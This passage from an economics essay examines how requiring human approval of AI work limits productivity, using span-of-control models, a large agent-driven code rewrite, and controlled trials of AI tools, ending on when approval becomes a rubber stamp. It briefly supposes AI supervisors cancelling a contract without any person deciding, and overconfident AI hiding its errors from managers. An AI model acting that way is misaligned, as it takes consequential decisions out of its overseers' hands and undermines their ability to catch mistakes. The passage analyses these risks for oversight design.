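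How much AI could speed up research also varies by field. In pure mathematics and software, nearly all of the work is thinking, so the speedup could be enormous if people delegated most of that work to AI. In drug development and particle physics, experiments take up much of the time, so the gains would be smaller. The economy needs progress in many fields at once, so slow fields limit overall growth, just as slow tasks limit progress within each field. Benjamin Jones calls this a "double bottleneck".

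### The burden of knowledge

Researchers also have more to learn than their predecessors did. Benjamin Jones found earlier that inventors were getting their first patents at older ages and that research teams were growing. He called the underlying problem the burden of knowledge. As knowledge accumulates, each person takes longer to reach the frontier and can master a smaller part of it, so discoveries require larger teams of more specialized people.

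AI could ease this burden by combining more knowledge than any one person could learn. It could explain an unfamiliar field to a biologist in an afternoon, or suggest a combination of materials that specialists in either one would miss. Part of the gain would be longer research careers. If researchers who now start independent work at 30 and retire at 65 could start at 25, they would have 40 productive years instead of 35. If φ is −2, this 14 percent increase in research effort would eventually add about 4.5 percent to the stock of ideas.

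The rest depends on how much the person in charge must understand. An AI system can combine results from chemistry, statistics and materials science without a specialist from each field. But if those specialists have to approve the plan and judge the result, the burden of knowledge falls on them. The further AI moves beyond what any one person knows, the more people have to approve its work. Under an approval rule, AI would therefore ease the burden most where people can judge a result without following how the system reached it, such as by testing whether a new alloy bears a load.

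### Measuring how much research AI can do

How much a fixed number of researchers could gain from AI depends on the share of their tasks it can do. Benjamin Jones proposes measuring that share field by field. He points to PaperBench, a 2025 test in which AI systems tried to replicate 20 machine learning papers. Its designers split the work into 8,316 separately graded tasks, and the best AI system scored 21 percent.

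In his model, if AI took over 21 percent of human research tasks, a fixed number of researchers would speed up at most 2.4-fold, even if AI did its share infinitely well. AI systems have improved since that test, so they could probably do a larger share now. But replicating a paper doesn't involve choosing the question or deciding whether the answer matters, and an approval rule would keep those tasks for people. The test also covers only machine learning, where most experiments run on computers.

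The percentage of tasks AI completes can also overstate its usefulness, because one mistake can ruin a whole project in work such as designing a rocket or a building. Benjamin Jones expects research teams in such fields to add checking tasks, and he thinks AI that can check its own work may be critical for reducing costly human checking. Requiring human approval would limit that reduction, because a person would still have to accept the result.

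## How many AI workers can one person direct?

Managers have never had time to check everything their staff do, so they leave most decisions to the staff and deal with the rest. The number of workers one person can direct is called their span of control. Economists have modelled what determines it since the 1970s, and their models show how far it would shrink if the workers were AI systems and people had to approve every decision.

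### Talented managers run larger firms

Lucas (1978), in *On the Size Distribution of Business Firms*, started from the idea that people differ in their talent for managing. The most talented become managers and the others work for them. Better managers get more out of each worker, so they run larger firms, but a manager's attention gets thinner as the firm grows. A simple version of the model is

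Y = x·N^θ,

where x is the manager's talent, N is the number of workers and θ is below one. With θ at 0.8, ten times as many workers produce 6.3 times as much. At a given wage, a manager with 10 percent more talent employs about 61 percent more workers. If the wage halves, every manager employs 32 times as many.

On this view, the number of AI workers per person could rise enormously as AI gets cheaper, and output would keep rising. But like the equations of Catalini and colleagues, the formula assumes that enough workers can always make up for a shortage of management. It also leaves out how managers spend their time, which an approval rule regulates.

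### Passing up the hard problems

Garicano (2000), in *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production*, focuses on managers' time. In his model, workers learn to solve the most common or easiest problems and pass the others up to specialists. Firms organise themselves this way because it is hard to find out in advance who can solve which problem. Alfred Sloan, who ran General Motors, described the same practice in 1924: "I work fairly hard, but on exceptions" (quoted in Ide and Talamàs, 2023, *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*).

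The span of control follows from the manager's time. Suppose each worker meets one problem an hour and passes up a share p of them, and each consultation takes c hours of the manager's time. A team of n workers then uses n·c·p hours of the manager's time every hour. The manager is fully busy when that equals one, so

n = 1/(c·p).

If a consultation takes six minutes, c is 0.1. A manager who must approve every action can then direct 10 AI workers, while one who manages by exception, hearing only about the hardest 1 percent of problems, can direct 1,000, or a hundred times as many.

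| Share of problems passed up | Span with 6-minute consultations | Span with 30-minute consultations |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 2 |
| 10% | 100 | 20 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 200 |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 2,000 |

The true gap is probably smaller, because the hardest problems take longer to solve. If routine approvals take 6 minutes and the hardest 1 percent take 30 minutes, a manager who handles only the hardest 1 percent can direct 200 AI workers, 20 times as many as one who approves everything.

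When a person approves only the plan and the result of each project, the number of AI workers they can direct depends on how long the projects take. If an AI worker needs 40 hours for a project and the person spends one hour in total on the two approvals, that person can keep 40 AI workers busy.

Faster AI doesn't help when a manager has to approve everything. If a manager can handle ten approvals an hour and each AI worker needs one, the manager can direct ten workers. If the workers become ten times as fast, each needs ten approvals an hour, so the manager can direct only one. Decisions per hour of human time are therefore a better measure than AI workers per person, which can mislead.

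In *Organization and inequality in a knowledge economy*, Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg (2006) extended the model to people with different skills. They found that easier access to knowledge and easier communication have opposite effects on wage inequality. Easier access to knowledge lets workers solve more problems themselves, whereas easier communication encourages them to ask for help. For AI workers, better training lowers p, and better tools for explaining a decision lower c. Under action approval, p is always 1, so firms can raise the span only by making each approval quicker.

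Workers in Garicano's model know when they are stuck, but AI systems often don't. Suppose an AI worker handles one problem an hour and gets 2 percent wrong. It recognises half of its errors and passes them to a manager, along with 0.5 percent of the problems it solved correctly. About 1.5 percent of problems then reach the manager, who can direct about 670 AI workers if each consultation takes six minutes. Nearly seven wrong answers an hour never reach the manager.

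If the same AI never recognised its mistakes, it would pass only about 0.5 percent of problems up to the manager. The manager's span would rise to about 2,000 AI workers, and about 40 wrong answers an hour would go uncaught. Overconfident AI therefore appears to need less supervision, so a large span is good only if the AI can tell which problems it can't solve.

### AI that only advises

In a 2025 paper in the *Journal of Political Economy*, Ide and Talamàs, economists at IESE Business School, use the same kind of model to compare autonomous AI with AI that can only assist people.

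In their economy, each person has a level of knowledge between 0 and 1, equal to the share of problems they can solve. People either work on problems, one at a time, or help workers who are stuck. Each request for help takes a fraction h of the helper's time, and h corresponds to c in the span formula. AI turns computing power into agents that all have the same knowledge, and there is enough computing power to create more agents than people can work with.

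Ide and Talamàs compare autonomous AI, which can work on problems by itself or advise people, with non-autonomous AI, which can only advise. AI might be limited to advising by its technical abilities or by law. They find that output is always higher with autonomous AI. People can use only so much advice, so when AI can only advise, some of the computing power goes unused. Autonomous AI can use that spare computing power to work on problems by itself.

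AI that only advises helps the least knowledgeable people most, because they can solve hard problems without paying a human expert and the AI doesn't compete with them for routine work. The most knowledgeable people earn less than they would with autonomous AI, because AI that only advises competes with them as advisers and does no routine work for them. The price of computing power falls to zero because some of it is idle, so all income goes to people.

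The most knowledgeable people gain from autonomous AI because they can give it work and handle only the problems it can't solve. This holds as long as consultations are quick enough and some such problems remain. People whose knowledge matches the AI's always lose, and the least knowledgeable gain only if the AI knows enough.

Ide and Talamàs also give a formula for the income of an expert who supervises AI workers:

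(z − z_AI)/(h·(1 − z_AI)),

where z is the expert's knowledge and z_AI is the AI's. For someone who can solve every problem, this is 1/h, however much the AI knows. With six-minute consultations, such an expert adds ten solved problems an hour when directing 20 AI workers that know half the answers, and still adds ten when directing 1,000 that know 99 percent. Better AI increases the number of workers the expert directs, but it would have solved all the other problems alone.

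Spare AI workers in their economy carry on without a supervisor, so the expert's span of control doesn't limit output. Under an approval rule it would, because those AI workers would have to wait for somebody to approve their work.

### What each arrangement can produce

AI that only advises is more restricted than tool AI under the approval rule, which could do the work itself and have a person approve the result. Ide and Talamàs don't model that arrangement, but it is easy to add. If every person approved AI work and each approval took a fraction h of an hour, output could reach 1/h solved problems per hour of human time.

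The table compares the arrangements, assuming that people's knowledge is spread evenly from 0 to 1, as in Ide and Talamàs's illustrations, and that a person spends an hour on each problem. The figures follow from Ide and Talamàs's equations, but the two didn't calculate these figures themselves.

| Arrangement | Problems solved per hour of human time, 30-minute consultations | Problems solved per hour of human time, 6-minute consultations |
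|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| AI only advises people | Up to 1 | Up to 1 |
| AI does the work and people approve every result | Up to 2 | Up to 10 |
| AI works autonomously and asks when stuck | Grows with computing power | Grows with computing power |

If each consultation takes six minutes, AI that only advises could raise output by at most 7 percent, while AI that does the work but needs human approval could raise it almost 11-fold. Only autonomous AI could keep raising output as computing power grew.

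The model is too pessimistic about assistants because it leaves out the time they save in practice. It assumes that a person needs the full hour for every problem, however good the AI's advice is, so advice can only turn failures into successes.

Ide and Talamàs do not estimate how much output the economy loses when AI can only advise, though they call measuring it an important task. In their model, the loss depends mostly on how much computing power they assume. They take that amount as given, but investors would stop building data centres if some computing power was idle and its price fell to zero. A ban on autonomous AI would therefore leave less equipment idle than the model implies, because much of it would never be built. The economy would still lose the output, but it would save the cost of the equipment.

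Ide and Talamàs argue that their model explains why evidence about AI and jobs appears to conflict. Studies of AI assistants mostly find the largest gains among less skilled workers. But Berger and colleagues, whom they cite, found that advertisements for entry-level office jobs fell after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, while those for executives rose. Ide and Talamàs think firms were already treating AI as a basic worker and not just as an adviser. That is plausible, but job advertisements also respond to interest rates and the business cycle, so they are weak evidence of AI's effect.

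### Spans in practice

Human managers direct far fewer workers than one person could direct with AI through management by exception. In the occupational survey, managers make up about 7 percent of American employees, or one for roughly every 14. The survey counts many first-line supervisors, such as those in kitchens and on building sites, under other occupations, so the true average is probably nearer ten employees per manager. At ten, each employee gets at most four hours of a manager's 40-hour week. If the employee makes 100 decisions a week, the manager has less than two and a half minutes for each, even with no other duties. Firms therefore already rely on management by exception.

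Managers differ widely in how many workers they direct. Geerolf (2014), in the preliminary draft *Zipf's Law for Firms*, used Garicano's model to predict how these spans vary. Among managers with large spans, those with ten times as many workers should be about a hundred times as rare, and Geerolf reports French data that fit. In the model, large spans are rare because workers who hardly ever need help are rare, and those few need very few managers. AI removes that scarcity because a firm with one reliable AI worker can run thousands of copies.

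Software developer Jarred Sumner has described directing AI agents on a much larger scale than most managers direct people. In May 2026 he used a pre-release Claude model to translate Bun, a program he created to run and package JavaScript code, from the programming language Zig into Rust. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) reports running about 50 workflows over 11 days. Each was a loop in which some agents did a task, others looked for mistakes, and agents then made corrections. At one stage he had 64 agents working at once. The agents made 6,502 commits (saved sets of changes) and added more than a million lines of code. Sumner estimates that a small team of engineers would have needed a year.

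Sumner could not have approved every change at that speed. At six minutes each, 6,502 approvals would have taken 650 hours, or 16 working weeks. In the busiest hour the agents made 695 commits, which would have taken one person about 70 hours to approve.

He put his time into the method instead. Before the agents wrote any code, he spent about three hours discussing with the model how to translate particular patterns. The model turned the discussion into a guide, which he read through. He then tried the process on 3 of the 1,448 files. During the main run he checked outputs for problems, and when he found one, he usually had the model change the workflow to prevent it from recurring. For example, when agents sharing a copy of the code began undoing each other's work early on, he had the workflow forbid the commands responsible.

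This resembles plan-and-result approval combined with sampling, and it is one self-reported case. Sumner works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and bought Bun in December 2025. An Anthropic event page credits the rewrite to "his team", so other people may have shared some of the supervision. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the agents wrote the new code in about two days, then took about 12 hours to fix some 1,600 errors that stopped it from running. The new version appears to work. Willison (2026), a developer who writes about AI, found the names of 563 Rust files inside the copy of Claude Code on his computer and concluded that the new version was running on millions of devices.

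The job was also unusually easy to supervise. The old program showed exactly what the new one should do, and Bun already had a test suite with a million checks that worked for either language. Sumner had written the original, so he knew what to look for. A manager directing AI agents to plan a marketing campaign or negotiate with suppliers would have no such tests and would have to judge far more of the work personally.

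The company that He and colleagues studied is more typical of everyday software work. Reviewers' workloads there doubled, and more code skipped human review. This suggests that firms can give reviewers more work than they can check carefully, though the quality of hurried approvals may suffer.

### AI supervisors under one person

A firm could let one person direct more AI workers by putting AI supervisors between them. Suppose each worker meets one problem an hour and refers 10 percent of its problems upward, and each layer of supervisors solves nine-tenths of the problems it receives. If each consultation takes six minutes, one person could direct 100 workers with no supervisors, 1,000 with one layer and 10,000 with two. With 1,000 workers, the supervisors would receive 100 problems an hour, which ten supervisors could handle if they also took six minutes per problem.

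Under action approval, adding layers of AI supervisors to check each problem first would not raise the limit above ten an hour, because the person would still have to approve every one.

The calculation also assumes the supervisors can solve problems the workers can't. In the model by Ide and Talamàs, all AI agents have the same knowledge, so an AI supervisor would get stuck on the same problems as the AI workers, and no firm uses AI in both roles.

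Sumner's account suggests that the model is too strict on this point. His AI reviewers were copies of the AI model that wrote the code, but they saw only the changes and were told to assume the code was wrong. In one case they found code that would release the same block of memory twice, a serious fault that the earlier automatic check had missed. A copy with a different task and less information can therefore notice things the original overlooks, but this doesn't show that it could solve nine-tenths of the problems the original couldn't.

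More layers also give the person at the top more influence over the outcome. Rosen (1982), in *Authority, Control, and the Distribution of Earnings*, argued that the effects of talent at the top pass down through the whole chain of command, which helps explain why large firms pay their chief executives so much. The effects of unclear instructions pass down in the same way. If each of three AI layers misread 5 percent of the instructions it received, about 14 percent would be wrong when they reached the bottom.

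Whether that person still makes every decision depends on what the AI supervisors may decide without asking. Suppose a person approves a plan to cut delivery costs by 5 percent. The AI supervisors divide it into ten smaller plans, and one supervisor cancels a contract with a haulage firm. The person chose the goal and can stop the work, which makes them what the European Commission's expert group called a human in command. But no person made the decision to cancel the contract, which is consequential for the haulage firm.

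To satisfy the approval rule, AI supervisors would have to refer every consequential decision to a person, however easy they found it. The number of AI workers one person could direct would then depend on how common such decisions are. In Anthropic's sample of tool calls, 0.8 percent appeared irreversible. If only those needed approval, a person spending six minutes on each could approve 10 an hour, enough to cover 1,250 actions. That would support 1,250 AI workers taking one action an hour each, but only about 12 taking 100 each.

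## What do controlled trials show about people working with AI tools?

Sumner's rewrite of Bun shows what one expert could do with 64 agents on a job that suited the agents unusually well. Randomized trials give a better idea of what ordinary workers gain from AI. Chance decides who gets the tool, so a later difference between the groups is probably due to it. In most of these trials the worker sees what the AI produces and chooses whether to use it, which is close to action approval. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) cites a review in which most of the measured gains are between 15 and 50 percent. Those gains are for single tasks, and the rise in finished products has been smaller.

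### Writing, customer support and consulting

Noy and Zhang, in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, tested ChatGPT in January and February 2023, when it ran on GPT-3.5. They gave 453 college-educated professionals, such as marketers, consultants and grant writers, two writing tasks typical of their jobs. A random half could use ChatGPT for the second task. The other half took 27 minutes on average to finish it, and the ChatGPT group took 11 minutes less, or about 40 percent. Professionals from the same occupations graded the texts without knowing who had used AI, and they marked the ChatGPT group 0.45 standard deviations higher, enough to lift an average writer above about two-thirds of the control group. If ChatGPT had no effect, differences as large as either of these would arise by chance less than once in a thousand trials.

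The participants added little to what ChatGPT wrote. A third of the ChatGPT group reported submitting ChatGPT's first answer unedited. Those who said they had edited were active for 3.3 minutes on average after pasting in the text, and people who spent longer editing didn't get better marks. The graders also marked raw ChatGPT answers, which scored as well as the texts people submitted.

Checking took little effort because the tasks needed no precise facts and no knowledge of a particular company or customer. In MIT Economics' *Study finds ChatGPT boosts worker productivity for some writing tasks*, Noy says the time savings are smaller in real jobs, where people have to check facts and write prompts. Most jobs also involve more than writing, and someone who spends a fifth of the week on such texts would save 8 percent of the week.

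*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), the best-known workplace study, followed 5,172 customer support agents whose employer introduced an AI assistant. The assistant was built on GPT-3, an earlier model than the one behind ChatGPT, and suggested replies during online chats that agents could use, edit or ignore. The study was not a randomized trial, but the company gave the assistant to agents at different times, so those who had it could be compared with those still waiting. Agents with the assistant resolved 15 percent more problems an hour. Less skilled agents resolved 30 percent more, while the most skilled worked slightly faster but the quality of their work fell slightly.

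Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the assistant mostly passed on the habits of the best agents to everyone else. If so, it raises productivity once, and the gain stops growing when the other agents have caught up. The assistant could even slow later progress. The best agents followed its suggestions more and more over time, although this made their own conversations slightly worse, and future versions of the AI would have fewer original answers to learn from.

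But the study also suggests that people can learn from approving AI's work, whereas the simple model of Catalini and colleagues assumes they learn nothing. When outages cut off the assistant, agents who had used it still did better than before they had it. New agents with the assistant performed as well after two months as agents without it did after more than six.

In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2023), a random subset of 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group got access to GPT-4. On 18 tasks that the researchers expected GPT-4 to do well, consultants with access completed 12 percent more tasks, worked 25 percent faster, and received higher ratings from graders. On another task, designed so that GPT-4 would probably get it wrong, consultants with access were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those without it. They were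 free to reject the AI's advice, so requiring a person's approval doesn't by itself ensure that people do as well as they would have alone.

### Why some programmers were slower with AI

Software has the most trials, and their results conflict. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), programmers competed to build a small web server in JavaScript. Those with GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code as the programmer types, finished in 56 percent less time. The task was short and self-contained, and similar ones probably appeared many times in the AI's training data.

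*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) studied developers doing their ordinary work. Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer offered Copilot to randomly chosen developers in 2022 and 2023, and the researchers counted the pull requests each developer completed.

METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran a stricter test. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) asked 16 developers to list real jobs they needed to do on large software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. A simulated coin flip determined whether the developer could use AI on each of the 246 jobs. Starting in August 2025, METR (2026) repeated the experiment with newer tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones.

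| Trial | AI tools | Participants | Result | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | Copilot's code suggestions, 2022–23 | 4,867 developers at three companies | 26% more pull requests | 6% to 46% more |
| Becker and colleagues | Mostly Cursor, a code editor, with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, early 2025 | 16 experienced developers | 19% more time per task | 2% to 39% more |
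| METR, returning developers | Tools of late 2025 | 10 experienced developers | 18% less time per task | 38% less to 9% more |
| METR, new developers | Tools of late 2025 | 47 developers on more varied projects | 4% less time per task | 15% less to 9% more |

The 26 percent in the first row averages estimates of 27 percent at Microsoft, 18 percent at Accenture and 54 percent at the manufacturer, and only Microsoft's is clearly distinguishable from zero. Accenture abandoned another experiment after laying off 42 percent of the participants, and the remaining data suggested fewer pull requests. Including those data lowers the combined gain to 21 percent. In each company, 30 to 40 percent of developers never tried the tool, and the 26 percent applies only to those who took it up because of the experiment.

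The developers in the 2025 trial expected AI to cut their working time by 24 percent. After the study they still believed it had saved them 20 percent, but AI had actually increased their time by 19 percent. Economists and AI researchers whom METR asked for forecasts predicted time savings of nearly 40 percent.

One reason for the slowdown was that the AI's work often failed inspection. Developers accepted fewer than 44 percent of its suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to clean up its code. Simple arithmetic shows how this can cost time. Suppose a task takes T minutes by hand, that prompting the AI and checking its answer takes c minutes, and that the developer accepts the answer with probability p and otherwise does the task by hand. The expected time is

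c + (1 − p)·T,

which is less than T only if p is greater than c/T. For a one-hour task with p at 40 percent, AI saves 9 minutes if checking takes 15 minutes, but it adds 6 minutes if checking takes 30. Better AI raises p, and once every answer is acceptable the task takes c minutes instead of T. In the same example, perfect AI would make a developer who needs 15 minutes to check each answer four times as fast, and only faster checking could improve on that.

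The slowdown may not carry over to other kinds of programming. Becker and colleagues studied developers who already knew their projects thoroughly and so had less to gain from help. AI slowed them most on the tasks they knew best. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code and had strict standards. The researchers noted that their results were consistent with substantial gains on small new projects or in unfamiliar code.

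METR's follow-up can't show how much this has changed, because some programmers refused to take part rather than work without AI. A pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour may have put others off. Between 30 and 50 percent of the developers said they held back tasks that they didn't want to risk having to do without AI. One avoided any task that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. The experiment therefore missed many of the cases where AI helps most, and METR thinks its estimates of AI's benefit are probably too low.

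Time was also hard to measure in the experiment, because some developers worked on something else while an agent ran. An experiment that measures one task at a time misses the gain from working on several at once, which is how a person directing AI agents would raise output most.

METR (2026) then asked people who use AI in their work to estimate its effect. The median answer was that AI made them three times as fast and multiplied the value of their work by 1.4 to 2, depending on the question. When the same question was asked about different dates, they said AI multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and 2 in March 2026, and predicted 2.5 for March 2027. METR's own staff, who knew how wrong the developers in the 2025 trial had been, gave lower figures than any other group. The rise over time is more believable than the size of the estimates, since people may overestimate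 by a similar amount each year.

### Doctors, mammograms and laboratory work

Medicine already requires a person to approve nearly everything, so it is closer than software to an economy where AI stays a tool. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 American doctors written cases to diagnose, and a random half could use GPT-4 alongside their usual references. The doctors with GPT-4 scored 76 percent and the others 74 percent, a difference that could easily be chance (the 95 percent interval runs from 4 points worse to 8 points better). GPT-4 working alone, with a prompt the researchers had written, scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it, so the doctors who could use it did not get its full benefit.

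In a second trial, by Goh and colleagues in 2025, GPT-4 did help doctors decide how to treat patients. The 92 doctors scored 6.5 points higher with GPT-4 than without it (confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2). But they also took about two minutes longer per case, so the tool improved their decisions but reduced the number they could make in a day. Doctors with GPT-4 scored about the same as GPT-4 alone. Both trials used written cases, so neither shows what would happen to real patients.

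The Swedish MASAI trial involved real patients and greatly reduced approvers' work. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. For half of the nearly 106,000 women in the trial, image-recognition software first scored each mammogram for cancer risk. Two radiologists then read those in the highest risk group and one read the rest, so a person still looked at every image. Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025 that this took 61,248 readings, 44 percent fewer than the 109,692 in the control group. Radiologists using the software also found 29 percent more cancers, 6.4 per 1,000 women compared with 5.0.

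The latest results, which Gommers and colleagues published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, cover cancers diagnosed between screenings, many of which the earlier screening had missed. There were 1.55 of these per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial was designed only to show that AI-supported screening was not appreciably worse, and it did.

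MASAI shows both ways output per approver can rise, through fewer decisions and more valuable ones. With AI support, radiologists did fewer readings per woman and found about 2.3 times as many cancers per reading. They did 1.15 readings per woman, and if a person must see every image, that number can't fall below 1, so even a perfect system could save only another 13 percent. Further savings would have to come from reading each image faster, which the trial didn't measure, or from letting the AI clear low-risk mammograms itself, which the approval rule would forbid.

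AI tools may help less with manual work. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to carry out a series of biology procedures. A randomly chosen half could use language models and the internet, while the rest could use only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core procedures, compared with five of the 76 without it. So few people finished that the trial could not have detected even a fairly large effect on completion. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual procedures, most clearly in growing cells, where 69 percent succeeded compared with 55 percent of the internet-only group. That difference falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Most beginners evidently needed practice as well as clear instructions.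 The trial used models from mid-2025, and newer ones may teach better.

### Whether a person improves on the AI

GPT-4 scored higher when it diagnosed alone. If the AI does better alone, requiring a person's approval might make the result worse as well as slower.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. People working with AI did considerably better than people alone. But on average they did 0.23 standard deviations worse (interval 0.07 to 0.39) than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

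The average combines opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the two together did better than either alone, but when the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance because people overruled good advice as well as bad. The losses came mainly from tasks in which a person chose between given options after seeing the AI's suggestion, much as an approver does. The combination seemed to help with tasks that involved making something, such as a text or an image, although only about a tenth of the results came from such tasks.

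Because AI keeps improving, a task where people are better than AI and their approval adds value may become one where their approval lowers quality. The approval rule would then reduce output through both the time approvers spend and the mistakes they introduce.

The experiments in the review date from 2020 to mid-2023, and most of them involved older kinds of AI. Newer results are mixed but no more favourable to the approver. Doctors with GPT-4 did as well as GPT-4 alone in the trial of treatment decisions, but much worse than it in the diagnosis trial. Nearly all of this evidence is about average accuracy on short tasks. An approver who prevents one disaster in ten thousand decisions could be worth having despite many small errors, and experiments with a few hundred decisions can't measure that benefit.

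### From code to released software

Even where AI clearly speeds up a task, the gain shrinks on the way to a finished product. Demirer and colleagues measured this at every stage of software production, using public records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main site where programmers share code, and Microsoft's data on who used its AI tools. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from one year earlier and compared the changes in their output.

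They distinguish three generations of tools. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types. Interactive agents write and edit code while the developer works alongside them. Unattended agents take a task and return a finished pull request for a person to review. The table gives the increase from each generation 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, and the total for someone who uses all three.

| Stage | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Unattended agents | All three together |
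|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | 3.9 times |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | 1.5 times |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | No estimate | 1.3 times |

A developer with all three tools changes 17 times as many lines of code and makes 180 percent more commits (saved sets of changes), but releases only 30 percent more software. Some of the extra code is padding, since AI writes at greater length than people do, but that can't explain why releases rise so much less than commits. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the human work at each later stage, such as reviewing changes, combining them and deciding that a version is ready. These stages are weak links of the kind Jones and Tonetti describe.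 At the company He and colleagues studied, more of the extra code got through these stages, partly because people stopped reviewing some of it.

The same data give the closest thing so far to a measured elasticity of substitution between AI's output and the human work that follows it. In the study's model, each stage combines the previous stage's output (weight 0.75) with human effort at that stage (weight 0.25). An elasticity of 0.25 fits the autocomplete results best. That is well below one and within the 0.2 to 0.5 range that Jones and his co-author have used for the whole economy.

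These values imply low ceilings. If AI wrote an unlimited amount of code but people did every later stage as before, the number of files changed would rise by 59 percent, commits by 32 percent, pull requests by 20 percent and releases by only 9 percent. If AI also did unlimited work at every stage before the release, releases could rise by at most 59 percent, which matches the earlier formula's result for a quarter of costs and a fixed amount of approving. If everyone who now does the earlier work moved to releasing software and did it equally well, there could be 6.3 times as many releases. Demirer and colleagues did not calculate these ceilings, and they call their model highly stylized. They fitted its only two adjustable numbers to the results of a tool from 2022.

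The 30 percent rise exceeds the 9 percent that unlimited code alone would allow. Agents also do part of the later work, such as opening pull requests, and according to the study, the gap between code and releases may narrow if tools take over more of that work. If people had to approve every decision, the gap could narrow only until approval was all the work that remained.

Releases are an imperfect measure of output, because a single release may now contain more improvements than it used to. The number of new apps and how much people use them are a second measure. Apple's App Store received 30,000 to 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025 and about 100,000 in April 2026. The number of new Chrome extensions also rose, and a long decline in new Android apps ended. But the total ratings or downloads that each month's new apps got in their first three months didn't rise in any of these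 stores. On the App Store, the share of new apps with fewer than 10 ratings after three months rose from about 79 to 86 percent.

The extra apps may be poor, or users may not have time to find the good ones. Demirer and colleagues can't tell which. If users lack the time, then both buyers' and approvers' attention limit output. Neither measure covers software that companies write for their own use, where better code could raise output without appearing in any store.

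The study is also not a trial. Developers chose when to adopt AI, and may have done so at the start of a busy period. To test for this, the researchers ran the same analysis on two products without AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect, but Docker, a tool for packaging software, appeared to raise commits by 23 percent. Part of the 180 percent may therefore come from developers adopting AI when they were already busy. The estimate for releases is even less certain, because most developers had issued none before adopting AI and dropped out of that part of the analysis.

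### What trials cannot measure

Trials compare people doing the same work with and without AI, which leaves out much of what new technology does for growth. They can't count products that nobody would have made without AI, or show what happens when a firm reorganises around the tool, for example by giving each approver an assistant that prepares decisions, or by replacing large teams with one person and many agents. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that new technologies often need investment in skills and new ways of working before they raise productivity. On that view, the early trials measure AI's effect when it is least productive.

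Other omissions make trials overstate the gains for the economy as a whole. A marketing department that writes better advertisements may win customers from a competitor, but total sales may not rise when every department has the same tool. Faster work on one task also raises output only if people do something useful with the hours they save. Forecasts for the whole economy based on task studies therefore require assumptions that the trials can't test.

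The trials are also out of date by the time people read them. The writing study used GPT-3.5, the doctors used GPT-4, and the latest software experiment covers the tools of late 2025. In the GitHub data, among developers who adopted Claude Code in its first three weeks, the effect on commits fell and levelled off while they used two successive versions of Anthropic's Opus model, then rose sharply when Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025. Autocomplete users in 2022, whose tool didn't change, showed no such increase. Better models seem to explain most of the growing gains, so an estimate from one year is a poor guide to the next.

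The most serious gap in the evidence on the approval rule is that trials rarely vary the person's authority. They compare workers who have AI with workers who don't, but estimating how much output the rule forgoes requires comparing AI that needs approval with AI that doesn't. The experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues combined did test AI alone, but they mainly compared performance on assigned tasks. Those scores can't show what would happen if AI treated patients, released programs or spent a company's money without approval, or how much an economy would gain or lose as a result.

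## When does human approval become a rubber stamp?

An approval rule limits growth only if approvers take time over their decisions. If they click "approve" without reading, the economy can grow almost as fast as it would with autonomous AI, but people no longer control what the AI does.

### What an approver needs

According to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the EU institutions' data protection regulator (EDPS), human oversight is meaningful if it improves a system's decisions and is more than a formality. Approvers need the means to step in, the information to judge the decision, the authority to override it, intentions that fit the role, and enough time and training.

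If one condition is missing, the others may not be enough. In 2020 the British exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm that gave about 40 percent of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and Ofqual's external advisers had no power to change the algorithm. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, a computer compared welfare claimants' reported income with tax records and produced debt notices. Staff were responsible for checking the notices and had the power to stop them, but managers set targets for the number issued, and many employees passed notices on without a proper review.

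People with real control also refuse some requests. A refusal rate near zero could mean that the AI is excellent or that nobody is checking. A firm's own records can't show which, because they contain only the errors that somebody caught, a problem that *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes. Suppose AI makes 200 errors in 10,000 cases. Careful approvers who catch 90 percent will report 180 errors, while careless ones who catch 10 percent will report 20 and make the same AI look nine times as reliable.

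### The most profitable checking time

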